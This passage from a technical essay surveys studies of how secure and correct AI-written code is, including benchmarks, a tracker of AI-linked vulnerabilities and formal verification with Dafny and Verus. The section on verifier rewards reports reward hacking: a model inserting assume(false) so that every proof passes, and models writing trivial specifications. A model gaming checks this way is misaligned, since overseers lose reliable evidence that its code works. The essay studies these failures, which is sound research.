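Their own study runs each program against an attack instead of using a scanner, and the two weaknesses that most models failed to prevent were log injection and HTTP response splitting, in which line breaks in a user's text let an attacker control part of a web server's reply. Scanner rules therefore can't be the main reason for the poor results on log injection. Tracing data between functions can't be the reason either, since these tasks also consist of single functions.

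A simpler explanation is that models imitate common practice. Warnings about SQL injection have appeared in textbooks and code reviews for decades, and many programmers use parameterised queries without thinking about attackers. Far fewer sanitise the text they write to a log. If so, log injection is another case where the model's most likely answer omits a check that it could write. Asking the same models whether `record_failure` has a flaw would test this directly.

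### Code that works and resists attack

Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval, a benchmark that several of the training studies also used. Its 119 tasks are in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, and cover 31 types of weakness. Each task involves an operation that can be insecure, but its description doesn't mention security. One set of tests checks that the program works, and another attacks it. For every task, CWEval includes one solution that passes only the first set and one that passes both, so a secure solution always exists.

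The study covered 32 models from seven developers, with three successive generations from each. It collected 100 answers per task from each model, or 380,800 programs in total. The newest models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The study did not include Anthropic's models.

The main measure is the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and resist the attack. This gap can stay the same while models improve. Suppose 60% of an older model's programs work and 40% both work and are secure, while its successor scores 90% and 70%. The gap is 20 points for both models, but the share of working programs with a flaw has fallen from 33% to 22%.

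Every developer's newest generation of models wrote more code that was both working and secure than its first. Every developer also narrowed the gap significantly on at least one measure, but none closed it. Google had the weakest result, with no significant narrowing when its models had a single attempt at each task. An earlier study with the same benchmark had found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were improving while Meta's open Llama models stagnated, which suggested that open models were falling behind. But Santos de Moura and colleagues found that all five developers of open models had narrowed the gap.

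Progress was uneven, and some newer models were worse than their predecessors at avoiding particular weaknesses. The newest proprietary models got worse at avoiding memory and integer errors, which are typical of C. Most models also had their highest rate of vulnerable code in C. In Veracode's tests, which don't include C, Java has by far the lowest pass rate, at 31%.

Running an attack doesn't always show whether code is secure. Security experts write the attacks for Alibaba's SecCodeBench-V2 benchmark, but a language model judges the cases where no test can give a definite answer (*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, 2026).

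### Whole applications

BaxBench (2025) requires a model to write the complete server side of an application. Researchers start the finished program, check that it works, and attack it as an outsider would. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, lists 392 tasks in the benchmark. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, attacks succeeded against about half of the applications that worked.

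That rate isn't comparable with the rates for single functions, because an application has many places where a flaw can occur. For example, suppose a model writes each function that handles users' data securely 93% of the time. If the flaws are independent, about 52% of its applications with ten such functions will have at least one flaw.

### Features in real projects

In an existing project, an agent can read the surrounding code, run tests and correct its work before it finishes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents in this setting with a benchmark called SusVibes. ("Vibe coding" means describing software to an agent and accepting the result with little review.)

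The researchers looked for changes to open-source Python projects that fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it. They restored each project to the version before the fix, removed the vulnerable feature, and had a model write a request for that feature without mentioning security. An agent then had to add the feature. The researchers kept a task only if the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed code passed both. They checked every security test by hand and revised those that would have rejected an equally secure alternative.

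The benchmark has 186 tasks in projects that average 236,000 lines of code. The reference solutions average 175 lines, compared with about 10 in CWEval. The best of the 12 combinations of agent and model was SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. It wrote a working feature in 57% of tasks (about 106), but its solution both worked and passed the security tests in only 11.8% of tasks (22).

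Telling the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, or having it identify the likely type itself, made the code more secure but lowered the share of working solutions by about seven percentage points.

The 11.8% doesn't show how often agents write vulnerable code in general, because Zhao and colleagues chose only features that human programmers had first implemented insecurely, so those programmers scored zero by the same standard. When Claude Sonnet 4 produced a working feature, it avoided the original programmer's mistake about one time in five. The 11.8% could even overstate how often the code is secure, since a typical task has only three or four security tests and a solution that passes them may have other flaws.

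Current models may do much better. In the closest recent evidence, an experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol usually wrote secure code when similar code nearby had the necessary check, but did so less than half the time when the nearby code lacked it. Those tasks came from places where programmers had once made a mistake, so they are also harder than average.

### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

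Benchmarks don't measure what happens after a model writes code. Reviewers may catch a flaw before release, or nobody may ever run the program. The Systems Software & Security Lab at Georgia Tech has therefore been counting vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced into published software.

Its tracker uses public security advisories, many of which have a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Unlike a CWE entry, a CVE entry describes one fault in one product. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* (2026) explains how the researchers find the change that fixed a vulnerability and use the project's history to find the earlier change that added the faulty lines. They then look for marks left by an AI tool, such as a line naming it as co-author. Finally, they use a language model to check whether the earlier change caused the vulnerability.

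Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* (2026) counted 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI tools between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high in severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that the monthly number rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

The researchers linked about 0.2% of the 46,831 advisories they scanned to AI tools, but this undercounts the vulnerabilities those tools cause. Only 24% of the advisories had a known fix, and the method can't trace the others. It also misses tools that leave no mark and projects that remove the marks. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, gave the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent that seems to have been largely written by AI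 tools and has more than 300 security advisories. The lab could confirm only about 20 of those cases. Zhao estimated that the true total across all projects is five to ten times the number detected.

The monthly rise is also hard to interpret. Programmers may be using AI tools more often, more of the tools may be leaving marks, or researchers may be examining a few popular projects more closely. Five of the ten newest entries on the tracker's front page in March concerned OpenClaw.

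One OpenClaw plugin lets an administrator list the users who may send it messages, but it accepted messages from everyone if the list was empty. This is the same kind of missed edge case as `last_n` with n equal to 0, but here it let strangers give instructions to an agent. Another plugin checked a sender's display name against its list of approved users. People can change their display names, so an attacker could get in by copying a name on the list.

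Neither of these flaws belongs to Veracode's four types. Both depend on what the application is supposed to allow, which a scanner with general rules would struggle to determine. Veracode left out path manipulation, in which an attacker's text leads a program to the wrong file, because the right check similarly depends on which paths are legitimate for the application. But a closely related flaw appears among the same ten entries. The Veracode series therefore provides little evidence about a group of weaknesses that occurs in deployed code.

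### Comparison with human programmers

These figures don't show whether models write less secure code than people do. Veracode hasn't published a human score on its 80 tasks. SusVibes includes only features that humans first implemented insecurely, and Georgia Tech's count has no matching count for human code. Zhao told The Register that the cases without detected AI involvement can't be assumed to be human work.

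Santos de Moura and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. That research is closer to a fair comparison, but it tested older assistants and measured the combined performance of developer and assistant.

Each of Veracode's tasks takes a programmer a few minutes, so the company could compare the models directly with professional developers by giving the developers the same 80 tasks, without mentioning security, and running the same scanner on their answers. If the developers also passed only 12% of the log injection tasks, the models' low score would reflect ordinary practice, and training on more human code would be unlikely to raise it.

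## Proofs, types and languages that exclude whole classes of bugs

Training makes a bug rarer, but a large program may still contain it. Suppose training cuts the share of functions in which a model forgets a necessary check from 10% to 1%. If the omissions are independent, a program with 200 functions that need a check will still be missing at least one check about 87% of the time. A compiler or proof checker can instead reject every program that has the fault, whichever model wrote it, although the model may then fail to produce anything the checker accepts.

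### What types rule out

A type specifies what kind of value a variable can hold, such as a whole number or a list of orders, and a type checker looks for code that conflicts with the declared types before the program runs. If `last_n` declares n to be a whole number, the checker rejects a call that passes a name or `None`. It still accepts 0, and it accepts the whole list as the result, because that is also a list of orders.

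More precise types exclude more bugs. Rust, a language for fast, low-level software, requires positions in a list to have a type that can't be negative, so the compiler rejects a direct translation of the Python slice `items[-n:]`. A Rust programmer would probably start the slice at the list's length minus n, which works when n is zero. If n is larger than the list's length, the program stops with an error instead of silently returning too few items.

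Types can also carry facts between functions. In Veracode's cross-site scripting tasks, a model couldn't tell whether other code had already escaped a customer's name. If a project gives escaped text its own type, and its web pages accept only that type, the compiler rejects any page that includes raw text.

### Enforcing types during generation

A coding tool can apply type rules while a model writes code, without retraining the model. In type-constrained generation, a checker removes tokens that can't lead to a well-typed program before the tool picks the next token. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) did this for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Across a varied set of models, the method more than halved compilation errors and consistently raised the share of programs that worked.

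It leaves the errors that types don't describe, including the one in `last_n`. It could also turn a visible error into a hidden one. Suppose a model is about to return `null` after a failed database lookup, in a function that must return a list. The checker rules out `null`, and the most probable remaining token may begin an empty list. The code would then compile but hide the failed lookup.

### Memory-safe languages

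C and C++ allow memory-safety bugs that Rust prevents in ordinary code, partly through ownership rules that its compiler enforces. Each value has one owner, and as long as one part of a program can change a value, no other part can use it. These rules exclude bugs such as using memory after the program has released it. Rust also checks list positions as the program runs and stops the program if one is out of range.

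In ordinary Rust, a missing bounds check like those in Sun and colleagues' experiment would crash the program instead of exposing memory. An attacker might still use the crash to shut down a server. Rust also relaxes some of its protections in blocks that a programmer marks `unsafe`. Memory safety also doesn't prevent SQL injection or log injection, since a forged log entry is valid text.

### A specification for `last_n`

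In formal verification, a checker tries to prove that code meets a written specification for every input it allows. Here is `last_n` in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Dafny has no negative slices, so the line that sets `start` spells out what Python does with `items[-n:]`:

```dafny
method LastN(items: seq<int>, n: nat) returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures |result| == (if n < |items| then n else |items|)
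  ensures result == items[|items| - |result|..]
{
  var start := if 0 < n < |items| then |items| - n else 0;
  result := items[start..];
}
```

The type `nat` allows whole numbers from zero upwards, and `|items|` is the length of the list. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions. The first requires n items, or all of them if the list is shorter, and the second requires them to come from the end of the list.

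Dafny turns the program and its specification into proof obligations, which are statements that must hold for every allowed input, and passes them to an automatic solver. It rejects this version because the first postcondition fails when n is 0 and the list isn't empty, a case nobody had to think of testing. Deleting `0 <` from the condition fixes the bug, and Dafny accepts the result. It also rejects the "obvious fix", `items[|items| - n..]`, because the start index can be negative.

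Now suppose the author replaces the first postcondition with a weaker one:

```dafny
  ensures |result| <= |items|
```

The postconditions now require only that the result is a suffix of the list. The whole list qualifies, so Dafny accepts the buggy version. It would also accept a function that always returns an empty list.

Dafny also accepts the buggy version if you add the precondition `requires n >= 1`. This is a reasonable contract inside a verified program, because Dafny rejects any call where it can't prove that n is at least 1. But if unverified code passes in a customer's setting from a web form, nothing enforces the precondition.

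This function needs nothing more from its author, but for most programs with loops the author must also supply loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass. For a function that searches a list from the front for a value, one invariant is that no position already checked holds that value.

### Using the checker as a reward

A verifier can replace the tests in reinforcement learning, and an accepted proof covers inputs that no test includes. A rejection is less informative, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out, because the specification may be wrong or the proof may be too hard to find. A pass-or-fail reward therefore gives no credit to a correct program without a complete proof.

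Models also find ways to satisfy a verifier without proving anything. In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B translate Dafny programs into Rust with proofs for Verus, a Rust verifier. They added its accepted translations to later prompts as examples, without changing the model's parameters. When they removed their filters, the model started using `assume(false)`, which makes Verus treat a falsehood as true. Anything follows from a falsehood, so every program passes. Once one such program was among the examples, the trick spread to the other translations.

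One of the filters prompts a model to satisfy each specification with a trivial program, and discards the specification if the model succeeds. This would catch the weak specification for `last_n`, since returning an empty list satisfies it.

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, met the same problem when they used GRPO to train models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. Rewarding every specification that the verifier accepted led the models to write trivial ones. The researchers added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. With P for preconditions and Q for postconditions, the new specification must satisfy:

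$$
P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{new}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{ref}})
$$

The first condition requires the new specification to allow every input the reference allows, which rules out adding `requires n >= 1`. The second requires it to guarantee at least as much as the reference does, which rules out the weak postcondition. This reward stopped the decline in quality. On 300 harder programs, the largest model's first attempt passed the verifier 14.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the reference specifications for training, so a specification could match its reference and still be wrong.

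### Partial credit for a proof

The most developed reward of this kind comes from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. The model receives a fixed specification and writes the code and proof, using the verifier's error messages to revise them over up to 20 turns. Its score is:

$$
s = \Omega - 1.0\,[\text{specification altered}] - 3.0\,[\text{something assumed}] + 2.0\,[\text{honestly verified}]
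$$

Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. Ω is the weighted share of proof obligations that the program meets, from 0 to 1. For code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, and safety obligations, such as keeping a slice within bounds, have a weight of 0.5. The researchers count the obligations before the attempt begins, so a model can't raise Ω by adding easy ones.

If `LastN` has two postconditions and one safety obligation, the scores are:

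| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct program | 3 |
| Python's rule, wrong at zero | 0.67 |
| Python's rule, with `requires n >= 1` added | 0 |
| Python's rule, with an assumption that n isn't 0 | -2 at most |

Partial credit for tests could reinforce a program that fails only at zero. The bonus for a complete proof makes that less likely here. If three of eight attempts are correct, four fail only at zero and one doesn't compile, each of the four that fail at zero gets an advantage of about -0.65.

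Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on programs from DafnyBench, a collection of mostly textbook algorithms and data structures. Training raised the share of held-out programs for which the model wrote verified code from 66.1% to 93.5%. The same training with a pass-or-fail reward raised it to 71.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference proofs lowered the share to 53.2%, perhaps because finished proofs don't show how to repair a failing one.

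Part of the gain came from a second model, trained only to write proofs, that could complete the first model's work; without it, the score was 88.7%. The percentages imply about 124 held-out programs. The researchers reported the version of each model that scored best on those same programs, so the scores for all the trained models are somewhat optimistic. Training on Dafny also raised the model's success rate with Verus, which it had not been trained on, from 17.2% to 36.6%.

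The same approach may help with ordinary code. On real GitHub issues, the model had to submit both a repository patch and a verified program describing the required behaviour. The share of issues it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Hidden tests also rewarded the patch during training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the proofs. Without the second model, the rate rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear upward trend over training.

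### Success rates without special training

General models have improved quickly as well. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on writing code and proofs from formal specifications, usually allowing five attempts and showing the model error messages between them. At least one model solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Lean is a language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), also working in Lean, later combined an automatic solver with a model that revises its code, invariants and proofs together, and solved 74% of one benchmark's tasks.

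*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,006 competition problems in Rust. Given the specification and the code, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote a valid proof for 13.82% of the problems on its first attempt. On a sample of 200 problems, it succeeded on 48.5% after up to ten rounds of repair.

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, had proofs for every problem in their copy of the benchmark by October 2026. Their tool translates the Rust code and its specification into Lean, where agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems at a median cost of $1.20 each. The agents could submit each proof up to 40 times but never needed more than seven.

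| Work | Language | Model writes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024 | Verus | Code and proof | 32.9%, with 256 samples and a search for repairs |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025, best single model | Dafny, Verus, Lean | Code and proof | 67.5%, 30.9%, 17.9% |
| Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026 | Lean | Code and proof | 74% |
| Ma and colleagues, 2026 | Dafny | Code and proof | 93.5% |
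| Serbanuta and colleagues, 2026 | Lean, for Rust code | Proof only | 100% |

The table covers different tasks, so it doesn't show a single trend. Serbanuta and colleagues also built the tool they tested. But the tool doesn't explain the whole improvement, because with Verus instead, Opus 5.5 proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs within ten attempts. The Verus reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them, whereas no Lean versions existed. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how far the result carries over to their customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

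### Who writes the specification?

The main objection to formal verification is that a proof based on a wrong specification guarantees the wrong behaviour, and writing a good specification takes skill and time. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs.

Models could also write the specifications, but they have been much worse at this than at writing code. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description for 97.51% of problems and a correct specification for 57.16%. No other model exceeded 28% on specifications. Newer models may do better, as they have with proofs.

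A model that sees the code can also copy its bug into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote alongside faulty programs. Most failed verification, as they should, but some passed despite the fault. Of the GPT-5.5 specifications that passed, 81.82% followed the faulty code and the rest were too weak. A model that follows the one-line `last_n`, for example, might specify that an argument of zero returns the whole list, and the proof would succeed.

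Testing can catch some specifications that are too weak. Xie and colleagues paired valid inputs with wrong outputs, mostly from mutants of the correct program, and looked for specifications that accepted them. They found 60 incomplete postconditions. One, for a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, with -1 if it is absent, allowed the answer -9 and -8. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) also used test assertions to expose weak postconditions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written for programs that passed verification.

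These tests can reveal a weak specification even if they don't include the edge case. The weak specification for `last_n` accepts a one-item result when n is 2, so an ordinary input exposes it. But a specification that is wrong only when n is 0 still needs a test at 0.

Human review remains necessary, but it isn't reliable either. Experts had reviewed Xie and colleagues' specifications for completeness before the tests found those 60. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations from another language. Verification also may not save a reviewer much reading. The median specification in VeriContest has 26 lines, and the median program has 33. For the real GitHub issues that Ma and colleagues used, the median specification has 117 lines.

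### Bugs outside the proof

A checker cannot detect that a customer wanted the newest order first if both the specification and the code put it last. A proof also cannot determine how code should handle a negative n if nobody has decided.

A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the verified code. For example, a proof might show that `refunded_so_far` raises an error whenever the database reports a failure. If the database sometimes returns an old balance without reporting a failure, the proof is still valid, but the shop can still pay a refund twice. *Igloo* (2020), a method for verifying distributed systems, lists the operating system, the hardware and the network among the things it relies on without verifying. Further proofs could remove some of these assumptions, but not the assumption about what an attacker can do.

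The verified program is sometimes not the one that runs. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), the benchmark behind the GitHub issues, the proof covers a separate model of the repository patch, so it guarantees that the patch resolves the issue only if the two behave in the same way. Before training, Ma and colleagues' agent verified its model of the required behaviour in 76.1% of tasks but resolved only 59.6% of the issues, so in at least 16.5% of tasks a valid proof accompanied a patch that failed the tests.

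CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, shows where bugs remain in a mature verified system. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), its releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. Most of the known problems were in the last stage, which writes out the machine instructions and isn't covered by the proof, and none were in the verified parts.
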